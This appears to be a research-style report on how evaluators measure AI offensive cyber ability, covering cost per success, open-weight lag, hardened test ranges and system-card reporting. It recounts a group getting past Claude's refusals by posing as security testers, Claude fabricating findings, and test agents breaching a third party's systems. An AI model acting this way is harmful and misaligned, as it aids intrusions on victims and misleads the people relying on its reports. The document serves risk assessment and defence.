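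AISI disabled Mythos 5's safeguards for the test but did not modify K3.1 Pro, which refused nothing. Moonshot had announced in October that it had reduced K3.1 Pro's offensive cyber abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Without results from before this change, we can't tell whether the reduction was small or whether K3.1 Pro would otherwise have beaten Mythos 5. AISI's results also don't show whether someone with the weights could restore the lost ability through training.

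K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held. The lag is closer to five months if measured to November, when Moonshot published the weights. It could be longer if a closed model older than Mythos 5 would have done as well on these networks.

### Closed models as advance notice

In July, AISI cautioned that its estimate didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By December, K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos Preview's successor. AISI argues that the gap between closed and open-weight models gives defenders advance notice of which capabilities will become available without a provider's protections.

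The next such notice may be the two Astra models' success on Zero Energy, which AISI reported on 1 December. If the lag stays at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model could do the same between April and July 2027, or earlier if the lag is counted from the Astra models' release dates. Faisal reports that AISI itself expects open-weight models to match today's closed frontier models during 2027. Both forecasts assume that companies with models this capable will keep publishing their weights.

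Testing a closed model gives defenders useful advance warning about open-weight models only if evaluators measure the most it can do. AISI estimated a 2-hour time horizon for the best models, but 14 hours with a larger token budget. Users of an open-weight model of the same ability could set any token budget they can afford, so defenders who planned around the 2-hour estimate would be preparing for much weaker attacks than that model could carry out.

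## What would these modifications cost an attacker?

Published studies measure the cost of attacks in different units. Wei gives the Princeton group's budget as 8 GPU-hours, or about $36. GPU-hours suit an attacker who rents chips, because they cover both training and running a model. Attackers who use a closed model pay by the token, so evaluators count tokens and convert them to dollars using the developer's price list. Both methods give the cost per attempt. Most attempts may fail, so a successful attack may cost more.

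### Cost per success

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes a measure that includes the failures. Cost per success is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed, or

cost per success = C / p,

where C is the average cost of an attempt and p is the success rate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes 100 attempts at $2 each and 4 succeed. The average cost per success is $200 / 4 = $50, which suggests that almost anyone could afford the attack, even though a 4% success rate makes the model seem weak. An attacker who spends $50 gets 25 attempts, which give a 64% chance of at least one success if they are independent. For a 90% chance, the attacker would need 57 attempts, or $114.

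Irregular gives two real cases from its private tests of a leading model. On a cryptography task, each run cost $3.81 and the model succeeded in 1.7% of runs, which works out to $224 per success. On a task that required moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, each run cost $40.18 and the model succeeded in 4.16% of runs, or $965 per success. Each success on the network task therefore cost about four times as much, even though the model succeeded more than twice as often.

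Such estimates can be very uncertain. One success in 24 runs would give a rate of 4.16%, so the $965 estimate may be based on a single success. If so, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success from about $190 to $38,000.

If no run succeeds, the formula can't give a cost per success, but the money spent still sets a rough minimum. An agent that fails n independent attempts probably has a success rate below 3/n (with 95% confidence), so a success would probably cost more than a third of what the tester has spent. Irregular wants evaluators to report this spending, since failing after $10,000 is very different from giving up after $2. By the same rule, the minimum cost per success would be about $3,300 in the first case and 67 cents in the second.

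### Why cost per success falls and then rises

Cost per success also depends on when the tester cuts off a run. In another invented example, an agent is run 100 times on a task. One run succeeds after spending $1, five after $2, fourteen after $5, five after $10 and one after $20. The other 74 never succeed. Each run stops when it succeeds or reaches its spending limit.

| Limit per run | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
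|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 | $100 | $100 |
| $2 | 6 | $199 | $33 |
| $5 | 20 | $481 | $24 |
| $10 | 25 | $881 | $35 |
| $20 | 26 | $1,631 | $63 |

With a $1 limit, nearly every run ends before the agent can finish, so the tester pays for many failed runs. Raising the limit from $5 to $10 costs another $400 and adds only five successes, at $80 each, so the average cost per success rises again.

AISI and Irregular found the same fall and rise on some of their difficult tasks. Past a certain point, a larger budget mostly prolongs runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake, gone down a dead end or met a problem it can't solve. AISI suggests calculating the cost at several budget limits, because testers who use only one may overestimate what an attacker would have to pay.

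The spending limit with the lowest cost per success is usually not the one with the highest success rate. In the invented example, the agent succeeds 20% of the time with a $5 limit and 26% with a $20 limit. An attacker who can start again would choose the $5 runs, but one who gets a single attempt at a stateful target would pay for the $20 run.

The same conflict appears in AISI's illustration of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The short runs use about 40 million tokens per success. The long runs use at least 117 million, because the 70% that fail each use the full 50 million. An attacker who can retry freely therefore spends less with short runs, provided short runs can solve the task at all.

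*Beyond Success Rate* reports that the open-weight DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of Cybench challenges with a limit of $0.80 per run and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10. The paper also reports that the price per solved challenge rose from $1.03 to $1.45.

Both prices seem to be three times too high by Irregular's definition, because the paper appears to divide the cost of three rounds of attempts by the average number of challenges solved in one round. Its total for Claude Opus 4.8 is $94.58, which is more than one round of 39 challenges could cost at a limit of $2.10 each. Dividing by the successes from all three rounds gives about $0.34 and $0.48 per success for DeepSeek. The extra successes at the higher limit cost about $1.53 each.

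### What evaluators have paid

Even long runs can be cheap. In a joint study by AISI and Irregular, AISI paid about $10 on average for a 50-million-token run, and always less than $60. Irregular paid under $1 per run on its easier tasks, up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, and nearly $100 on a few of the hardest.

Prices also vary greatly between models. In its July 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models, AISI estimated the price of a 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range:

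- about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6
- $46 with GLM-5.2
- $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro

AISI used the developers' advertised prices, but it ran the open-weight models through other providers, so the real computing costs may differ. The prices are also per attempt, and none of these models completed The Last Ones in AISI's published tests. V4-Pro, the cheapest, made the least progress.

AISI made a fairer comparison using only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, while Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. V4-Pro cost $0.28, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. That saving applies only to tasks V4-Pro can do reliably.

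Two other studies allow a cost comparison across types of task. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) ran several open-weight agents in parallel on 869 *ExploitGym* problems. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) used agents to find and exploit four common types of flaw in add-on packages for Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside a browser. The table shows the published results converted to cost per success.

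| Task | Model or system | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Common flaws in Node.js packages | The study's own agents | $0.05 |
| Cybench | DeepSeek v4 Flash, $0.80 limit | $0.34 |
| Cybench | GPT-5.5, $2.10 limit | $0.39 |
| ExploitGym | DoGNAVY-Exploit with GLM-5.2 | $53 |
| ExploitGym | DoGNAVY-Exploit with GLM-5.3 | $116 |
| ExploitGym | GPT-5.5 | $239 |
| Irregular's cryptography task | Unnamed leading model | $224 |
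| Irregular's network task | Unnamed leading model | $965 |

GPT-5.5 costs about 600 times more per success on *ExploitGym* than on Cybench, so a cost per success means little unless the task is specified. A model with a lower cost per success also isn't necessarily more capable. GLM-5.3 produced more exploits than GLM-5.2, but each cost about twice as much.

A newer model can also lower the cost per success even if token prices stay the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports Irregular's estimate that Astra's cost per success is roughly a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming both models cost the same per token. Some of the saving comes from Astra failing less often. On Irregular's long attack scenarios, Astra succeeded 59% of the time and Sol 27%, which would more than halve the cost per success even if each run cost the same.

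Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives no such fraction. It describes only the successful runs as substantially less expensive, which may be a different measure. On Irregular's cryptography task, a successful run cost $2.87 on average, but getting one cost $224 when failed runs are included.

### Which attacker should the budget represent?

The most specific public description of an attacker and their budget comes from the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for developers of the most advanced models. It defines "non-state external threats" as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. These attackers already have major attack infrastructure but no access to the target organisation.

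However, the Code uses this definition for protecting model weights from theft. Its elicitation rules require developers to at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors relevant to each risk scenario, but don't specify a budget. An evaluator could use the €1 million figure, but the Code doesn't require this.

It is also unclear how much of the €1 million would be spent on computing. Google DeepMind prices an expert's time at $500,000 a year, and at that rate ten people would cost $1.25 million for three months. If the budget doesn't have to cover their wages, $1 million would buy more than 11,000 attempts at a range at $85 each.

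RAND, an American research institute, ranks attackers in five tiers to help protect model weights. The lowest tier is amateurs, followed by professionals making opportunistic attacks, then crime syndicates and insiders, then the standard operations of leading state groups. The top tier is a leading state's highest-priority operations, in which about 1,000 experts work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

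RAND's tiers are a poor guide to elicitation budgets. RAND groups crime syndicates with disgruntled employees because defending against them takes a similar level of investment. A disgruntled employee may have valuable access but no money for computing, while a syndicate may have the money but not the access.

OpenAI's threat model for Astra covers both well-resourced actors and smaller operations. OpenAI considers whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort that an attack takes. Astra may help a small group much more than it helps a government that already employs experts.

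The attacker's aim matters as much as their wealth. Irregular argues that cost per success is a useful measure when the attackers are criminals who can attack many targets, retry after failures and accept that most attempts won't work. For them, even $1,000 per success may be affordable. The measure is less useful for a state attacking one well-defended system, where a failed attempt can alert the defenders. The state cares more about its chance of succeeding within a few attempts than about the cost of each one.

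Testers could report separate results for an amateur with tens of dollars and a criminal group with thousands. For a state operation, they could focus mainly on how reliable and stealthy the agent is.

### What AI saves at each stage of an attack

A cheap AI run matters most if it replaces something expensive. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, therefore examines how much AI lowers the cost of each stage of an attack. It focuses mainly on a "cost collapse", in which AI makes it cheap to carry out stages that used to require rare skills or months of work.

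Rodriguez and colleagues used more than 12,000 real cases of attempted AI use in cyberattacks to assemble a "basket" of seven typical kinds of attack, similar to the basket of goods economists use to measure inflation. They looked for expensive stages in each attack and chose tests of the skills those stages require. An evaluator would then combine the results into a score for how much a model could reduce an attacker's costs.

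To find the expensive stages of an attack, researchers asked ten security experts at Google to estimate how many working days a typical Google specialist would need to repeat 13 major historical attacks without AI, plus any direct expenses. The researchers converted the days to dollars and called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total resources.

Preparing the attack software (weaponization) was the most common bottleneck, averaging 36% of the resources and about $206,700. Reconnaissance, or gathering information about the target, averaged 19% and about $44,800. The averages are sensitive to unusual cases. The final stage, in which attackers steal data or do damage, averaged $525,000 with the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign and $16,500 without it.

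If AI made weaponization free, an average attack would still cost 64% as much as before. A team limited by its experts' time could carry out about 1.6 times as many attacks, assuming each stage's share of expert time matched its share of the cost. Savings would be much larger only if AI also helped with other stages or let attackers reuse the same software against many targets.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 private challenges, and it solved 11. It succeeded 40% of the time on tasks such as avoiding detection, but only about 6% of the time on exploiting vulnerabilities. They concluded that the model couldn't give attackers breakthrough abilities. Their published results are mostly solve rates by stage, so they don't show how much money the model would save an attacker.

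Comparing the $206,700 for weaponization with the $116 for an *ExploitGym* success to fill this gap would be misleading, because *ExploitGym* gives the agent a known flaw and an input that triggers it, while the experts estimated the cost of preparing some of the most damaging attacks in history.

Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that attackers could choose different targets if the steps that limit their operations became cheaper. A 50-person software company may be safe today mainly because skilled attackers have more valuable targets. If AI does the specialist work, attackers may find small companies worth the effort, even if people still direct the operation.

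Whether this leads to more harm depends on more than the price. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes per year, and the chance of success. It also models whether AI lets attackers reach more valuable or better-defended victims. Cheaper runs mainly increase the number of attempts.

### What these prices leave out

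Most published prices cover only payments to the model's provider. *Beyond Success Rate* leaves out computing infrastructure, storage and the time of human analysts. A fuller estimate would add the cost of preparation:

full cost per success = F / m + C / p,

where F is the cost of preparation and m is the number of successes the attacker gets from it.

Skilled labour can make F large. At DeepMind's rate of roughly $250 an hour, the 500 or so hours that CAI's developers spent on their scaffold would cost about $125,000. This adds $125 to the cost of each success if the attacker succeeds 1,000 times, but an attacker with one target would have to recover the full amount from a single success. F also includes the cost of prompts, scaffolds and training runs that the attacker abandoned. Someone who downloads a published scaffold avoids most of this cost.

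Attackers now need less skill, at least against simple targets. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, CTF challenges from an earlier study with human participants. In that study, people using chatbots from August 2025 had almost never solved the harder challenges, even with eight hours. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real hacking knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only when a process got stuck.

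A model's list price also matters little to an attacker whose requests it refuses. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts at Cybench. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106, yet it had the lowest price per solved challenge in the study because refusals cost almost nothing. An attacker would have to bypass the refusals, obtain approved access or switch to another model.

The risk of being caught is harder to price. *StealthBench* (2026) partly addresses this by reporting separately the cost of a success that three AI judges also consider stealthy. A stealthy success cost about $0.54 with GLM 5.2 and $2.05 with GPT-5.6 Sol. But these figures rely on AI judges rather than real defenders, and they don't include what an attacker would lose through arrest or the exposure of a valuable exploit.

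Active defenders also raise an attacker's costs by making attempts fail. If they halve the success rate, the cost per success doubles, and if they stop every attack, no budget for retries is enough. Costs measured on undefended ranges are therefore likely to be too low for well-defended networks. In the study by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, AI defenders that stopped every flag capture cost as little as $1.31 per session.

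### Why any fixed budget goes out of date

Irregular warns that a task costing $500 today might cost $50 a year later. At the original price, $224 buys about 59 attempts at Irregular's cryptography task and a 64% chance of success. If the price fell tenfold, the same money would buy nearly 590 attempts and make success almost certain, even if the model hadn't improved.

Token budgets also become outdated, because newer models may need fewer tokens. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges in a reverse-engineering benchmark within four attempts, while Sol solved 68.7%. Astra used about a quarter as many output tokens as Sol.

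Irregular suggests reporting token counts alongside dollar costs and repeating the tests regularly. Readers can use the token counts to update an old result when prices change, but they need a new test to learn whether a cheaper model can now do the same work.

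## Do real attackers modify agents, and do test results carry over to real targets?

These prices matter only if attackers adapt agents and the adapted agents work outside a laboratory. Some attackers clearly do adapt them. Anthropic described one case in detail in 2025, and by late 2026 government agencies were warning about many more. It is harder to tell how well test results carry over, because that depends so much on the target.

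### An espionage campaign run through a coding agent

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code to break into computer networks. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

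Claude is a closed model, so the group couldn't retrain it and instead built a scaffold around it. The scaffold split each operation into small tasks, gave them to several copies of Claude, and kept records so that work could resume days later. The group also wrote prompts that presented the work as legitimate security testing, which got past Claude's refusals for a while. Most of the hacking tools were standard open-source ones, and the group's own programming went into connecting them to Claude.

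Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting to attacking, whether to use stolen passwords, and what data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

If people supply only 10% to 20% of the effort, the same team could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. That assumes Claude's work was as good as the human work it replaced, but Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its claims. CTF results don't reflect this extra work because CTFs check answers automatically.

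Outsiders have little evidence to check Anthropic's account against. Anthropic names no victims and publishes none of the technical traces that other defenders could look for in their own records. It bases the 80% to 90% estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests but doesn't show the calculation. It also calls this the first documented cyberattack largely carried out without human intervention at scale, although people approved the major steps. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, includes the campaign but describes the group's link to China as likely, which is slightly more cautious than Anthropic's attribution.

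### Ready-made agents in 2026

Attackers can now use a scaffold that somebody else has built, whereas the group in Anthropic's case had to build its own. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers use scaffolds designed for authorised security testing, and run them on cheap open-weight models or on access bought from illegal resellers. The most prominent scaffold, Artex, was reportedly behind an October incident at the European Commission. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

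The NCSC considers these agents cheap to run at scale, and faster and more thorough than human attackers working without them. The agents also learn from failures immediately, much like those in the Princeton study that rewrote their prompts between attempts. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. They also generate a lot of suspicious activity, which makes them easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that future versions may be stealthier.

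Neither Anthropic nor the NCSC describes an attacker who retrained a model. This is only weak evidence that attackers don't retrain models, because developers can't monitor open-weight models and a victim may be unable to tell which version of a model was used in an intrusion.

It is also unclear whether AI has increased the total number of attacks. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still seen no matching rise in exploitation in early November. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced its "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, without giving a number. Attackers may be using AI for operations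 they would have carried out anyway, or the increase may have been too recent to show up in the earlier statements.

### What tests leave out

AISI's earlier ranges were undefended and did not penalise agents for setting off alarms. For this reason, after Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI said it could not be sure the model would succeed against well-defended systems (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*). Ghanem (2025) also criticised CTFs for representing defensive monitoring poorly, in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*.

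Even a small chance of detection adds up over a long attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones carries a 5% chance that defenders notice the agent and shut it out. An agent that never makes a mistake would then finish with probability

0.95³² ≈ 0.19.

With a 1% chance of detection per step, the result is about 0.72. Both agents would score 100% on a range without defenders. Real detection is less regular, because some steps are much noisier than others and defenders may ignore an alarm, but a score from an undefended range doesn't measure the effect of detection at all.

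Tests also differ from real targets when designers build in a flaw, because at least one route to the goal then exists and an agent that keeps looking can find it. A real network may have no practical route, or the attacker may first have to work out what is worth attacking.

Yet a real network can also be easier to break into than a test network, because it may contain forgotten accounts, old software and exposed passwords. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. Martin reports that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in one incident, agents running *ExploitGym* compromised a third party's systems. These incidents are good evidence that agents can get into real systems with basic weaknesses, but they provide little evidence about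 well-protected ones.

### A harder network with no planted route

AISI designed Zero Energy to be closer to a well-protected network. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the range as a fictional research company whose corporate, management and research systems each have a separate structure for controlling user accounts. The network encrypts or signs its internal traffic, has a dedicated workstation for administrators and runs software that looks for malicious activity on individual machines. The agent starts with a network connection but no passwords, and has to gain administrative control of the research systems.

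GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI gave the agents only the objective. The two Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour on its earlier ranges.

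GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The five hours in the headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, is presumably the time of the fastest run. At the rate Google DeepMind uses, $168 would pay for about 40 minutes of a security expert's time.

The result also depended on a large token budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at 50 million, at least half would have ended before the agent finished, and the model would have looked much less reliable.

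AISI lists several reasons to interpret the result cautiously. The range's machines had automated protection, but no security team watched for alarms, and neither people nor AI responded to the intrusion. AISI had to turn off some Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, because they didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services.

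A mistake in the router's configuration also helped the agents. AISI had meant them to break into the outer machines before they could reach the protected internal services, but the mistake let them skip this stage. AISI hadn't planted an attack route, and real companies make such mistakes too, so the result is still informative. However, it doesn't show that the models could have broken through the outer defences.

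The model succeeded in all 12 runs, but its true success rate could be as low as about 74%. That figure applies only to repeated attacks on this network, with the same router mistake each time. More runs would narrow the estimate, but AISI would need to test more networks to learn how often the model would succeed elsewhere.

The NCSC still warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the models' progress changes the risk for all organisations.

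### Attacks on real software and hardware

Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real products before AISI published its result. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite has 226 challenges involving current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, in which testers have planted no flaws. Each challenge gives the model a goal that testers can check. Some require the model to discover a new weakness, while others let it exploit a known one in a realistic set-up.

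| FrontierCyber challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

Astra found several zero-days (previously unknown flaws), including one in a widely used database system, so its gains aren't limited to artificial exercises. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

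Irregular's difficulty levels are predictions, and they don't match how the models performed. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. The score of zero on Elite challenges is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show how far Astra was from solving one.

In Irregular's separate tests of single skills, progress was slowest in evasion, the skill most relevant to a defended network. Astra scored 52% in evasion, compared with 51% for Sol, but succeeded every time in the network attack and exploitation categories. A model can therefore become much better at breaking in while barely improving at staying hidden.

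### How OpenAI's experts got further

OpenAI's own experts reported stronger results for Astra. It found previously unknown flaws in both a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and combined them into working attacks. The browser attack escaped the sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page away from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine. The operating system attack gave an ordinary user full control of the system.

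This and Irregular's statement about hardened targets can both be true, because the two companies were answering different questions. Irregular measured how often Astra solved a fixed set of challenges, while OpenAI's experts wanted to know whether Astra could break particular targets at all, which takes only one success. A model could fail on a target in Irregular's suite and still break it with more attempts, a larger budget or an expert's guidance.

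The targets also differed. "Hardened" has no agreed definition, so the browser and operating system in OpenAI's tests may have been easier to attack than what Irregular calls fully hardened. Irregular also had Astra attack a browser with the content sandbox disabled. Astra found a flaw and ran its own code inside the browser, but a complete attack would have needed another flaw to escape the sandbox. OpenAI reports that Astra escaped a sandbox this way in OpenAI's tests.

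OpenAI's result belongs near the upper end of the range of risk Astra poses, since experts led the work and had access to capabilities that ordinary users don't get. We can't tell from it how likely another attempt would be to succeed, because OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many targets the experts tried, how often Astra failed or how much they guided it. The finding led OpenAI to classify Astra as Critical for cybersecurity and delay parts of its development and release while the company strengthened safeguards.

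Both attacks also leave a lot for an attacker to do. The browser attack works only if someone gets a victim to open a malicious file, and the operating-system attack requires an existing account on the machine. After either attack, the attacker still has to move through the victim's network without being stopped.

OpenAI's benchmark results are another reason not to rely on a single test. Astra scored 100% on *ExploitBench*, which uses known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Because the model might have seen some of the flaws or solutions in training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 more recent flaws. Astra scored 39% on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch.

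Prior exposure may not explain the whole drop. The original benchmark's designers chose flaws that they knew or strongly suspected would let an attacker run code. If OpenAI didn't apply the same filter, some of the 20 newer flaws may be impossible to exploit fully. Still, anyone who saw only the 100% score would greatly overestimate Astra's ability to exploit a flaw that became public last month. Astra also found and used two zero-days during the newer test, so memory alone doesn't explain its ability to attack real software.

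### Evidence from software makers

Software makers use models to look for flaws in their own products, and their results can also show how well a model does on real code. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for this purpose through Project Glasswing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compares what these organisations found with the model's benchmark scores.

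Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Some of the public argument about the model arose because people confused an early version, which scored about the same as GPT-5.5, with the much stronger version released in April.

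The index mostly measures how well models write exploits for flaws that testers have already identified. To study how flaws are found, Epoch AI looked at 21 notable organisations. They disclosed 142% more serious flaws in April 2026 than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. The new model may not explain all of this increase, because Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits to pay for its use. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money. The effect of a larger budget can therefore be mistaken for the effect of a better model in real-world data, as it can in laboratory tests.

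The gain also depended on how carefully people had already searched the code. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers. But on curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four false ones. The developers had reportedly used several AI scanners before, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the new model was notably better at finding problems.

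Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in writing exploits, but that its practical advantage in finding flaws is uncertain. It seems to raise fewer false alarms than earlier models and to judge better which flaws are serious. This could also matter to attackers, since Anthropic's case shows that an unreliable agent requires a lot of checking.

### What a high upper range means for harm

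If an agent completes a realistic attack in its best configuration, defenders should stop assuming that the attack requires a skilled person. But the agent's success rate in tests doesn't measure the chance that a real attack would succeed. For instance, the provider of a closed model may intervene. Anthropic detected the 2025 campaign because it went on for so long, and then banned the accounts.

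A low upper range can be more informative, because an agent that fails on an undefended network even with a large budget and a good scaffold will probably also fail on a similar network with active defenders. That conclusion is only as reliable as the elicitation, and it doesn't apply to a neglected network where an exposed password would be enough.

The attacks that the NCSC describes are much less advanced than what the best models can do. While the best closed models were solving Zero Energy, attackers were running ready-made scaffolds on cheap models and exploiting familiar weaknesses. These simpler attacks can still cause more total harm than advanced ones if AI makes them numerous enough. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 attempts with a 2% success rate produce an average of 20 intrusions, while one attempt with a 50% success rate produces an average of 0.5. The single attempt causes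 more expected harm only if its target is more than 40 times as valuable.

The NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster, more efficient and able to operate at a larger scale, without fundamentally changing their goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). For the next few months, what a cheap agent can do to a neglected network may therefore predict the number of intrusions better than Astra's best result. That result matters more to organisations whose defences already stop ordinary attacks, because they have relied on more sophisticated attacks requiring skill and time.

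## What do developers and institutes report now, and what has been proposed?

Developers publish many of their cyber results in system cards, which are documents released with a new model that describe its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra shows how some results change with more computing power or extra attempts, but it contains little about how they change with other prompts, scaffolds or further training. Researchers have proposed several ways to make such reports more complete.

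### From a single score to a comparison

The simplest report gives one score from one set-up, such as the 40% that CAISI measured for Kimi K2 Thinking on Cybench. Readers can compare this score with others from the same set-up, but they can't tell how much a better set-up would raise it.

A developer can warn that a score is a lower bound: the model can do at least this well and possibly better. For example, OpenAI reports that Astra broke into 10 of 22 targets in an in-house test called Sandbox Bench, and it applies a general warning of this kind to all its capability tests. The warning doesn't indicate how much better the model could do. In a better configuration, Astra might have broken into 11 targets or all 22.

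A curve shows how the result changes with one variable. AISI plots success against tokens, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 plots results against reasoning effort, or how much thinking the model does. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, AISI treats the final score as a lower bound. A flat curve suggests that increasing that variable further would add little, but changing something else could still raise the score.

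Comparing several kinds of modification covers more of what an attacker could do. The Princeton group compared retries, longer runs, prompts, workflows and training on the same tasks, with at most $36 of computing. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss combined retraining with web browsing and repeated attempts. Both groups tested open-weight models that are now far behind the best.

### What developers reported in November 2025

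In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, compared what eight developers had published about elicitation, using the methods named in the EU's code of practice as a checklist. Three had reported something, and the table shows what they disclosed about cyber tests.

| Change to the configuration | Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | OpenAI (GPT-5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
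|---|---|---|---|
| More computing or attempts | Flexible token limits | 12 attempts | 10 to 50 attempts |
| Scaffold | Resets and automatic summaries | "Where relevant", tests not specified | Step-by-step reasoning and reflection loops |
| Tools | Code editor and command line | Yes | Yes |
| Prompts | Not listed for cyber | "Where relevant", tests not specified | Yes |
| Further training | Not listed for cyber | "Where relevant", tests not specified | Not listed |

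Anthropic reported results for "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual refusals, but only in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The institute found no mention of elicitation methods for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, though these companies may have done such work without publishing it. Three of the models it checked, Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 and GLM-4.6, have public weights, so anyone with the hardware can modify them in every way listed in the table. For these three models, readers had the least information about the effects of such modifications.

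### How OpenAI reports Astra's cyber results

In the Astra card, published in September 2026, OpenAI says it tried several elicitation methods, "including scaffolding and prompting where relevant". It warns that more prompting or fine-tuning, longer runs, new kinds of interaction or other scaffolds could reveal abilities that its tests didn't detect. For most of the cyber tests, OpenAI doesn't specify which prompts or scaffolds it tried. The institute had found the same omission in the GPT-5 card.

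The form of the results varies from test to test. OpenAI's text gives some of the figures below, and noze lists the others.

| Test | Tasks | Form of the result | Astra's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws | Progress combined over five attempts | 100% |
| Newer version of ExploitBench | Recent flaws only | Success rate, with tokens used | 39.0% |
| SEC-Bench Pro (finding flaws) | 183 flaws | Success rate | 85.4% |
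| ExploitGym | 869 known flaws | Curve over output tokens | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench (reverse engineering) | 262 compiled files from 19 programs | pass@1 and pass@4 | 88.0% and 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | 22 targets | Number solved | 10 |
| Irregular's CyScenarioBench | 10 attack scenarios | Solved at least once, and average success | 9 of 10, and 59% |

On ExploitBench, Astra earns full credit for a flaw if any of its five attempts ends with it running code of its choice. Otherwise, OpenAI counts the different stages Astra reached across all five attempts and divides by 16. Suppose one attempt reaches eight stages and another reaches four that the first one missed. Astra then scores 12/16, or 75%, although neither attempt reached more than half the stages.

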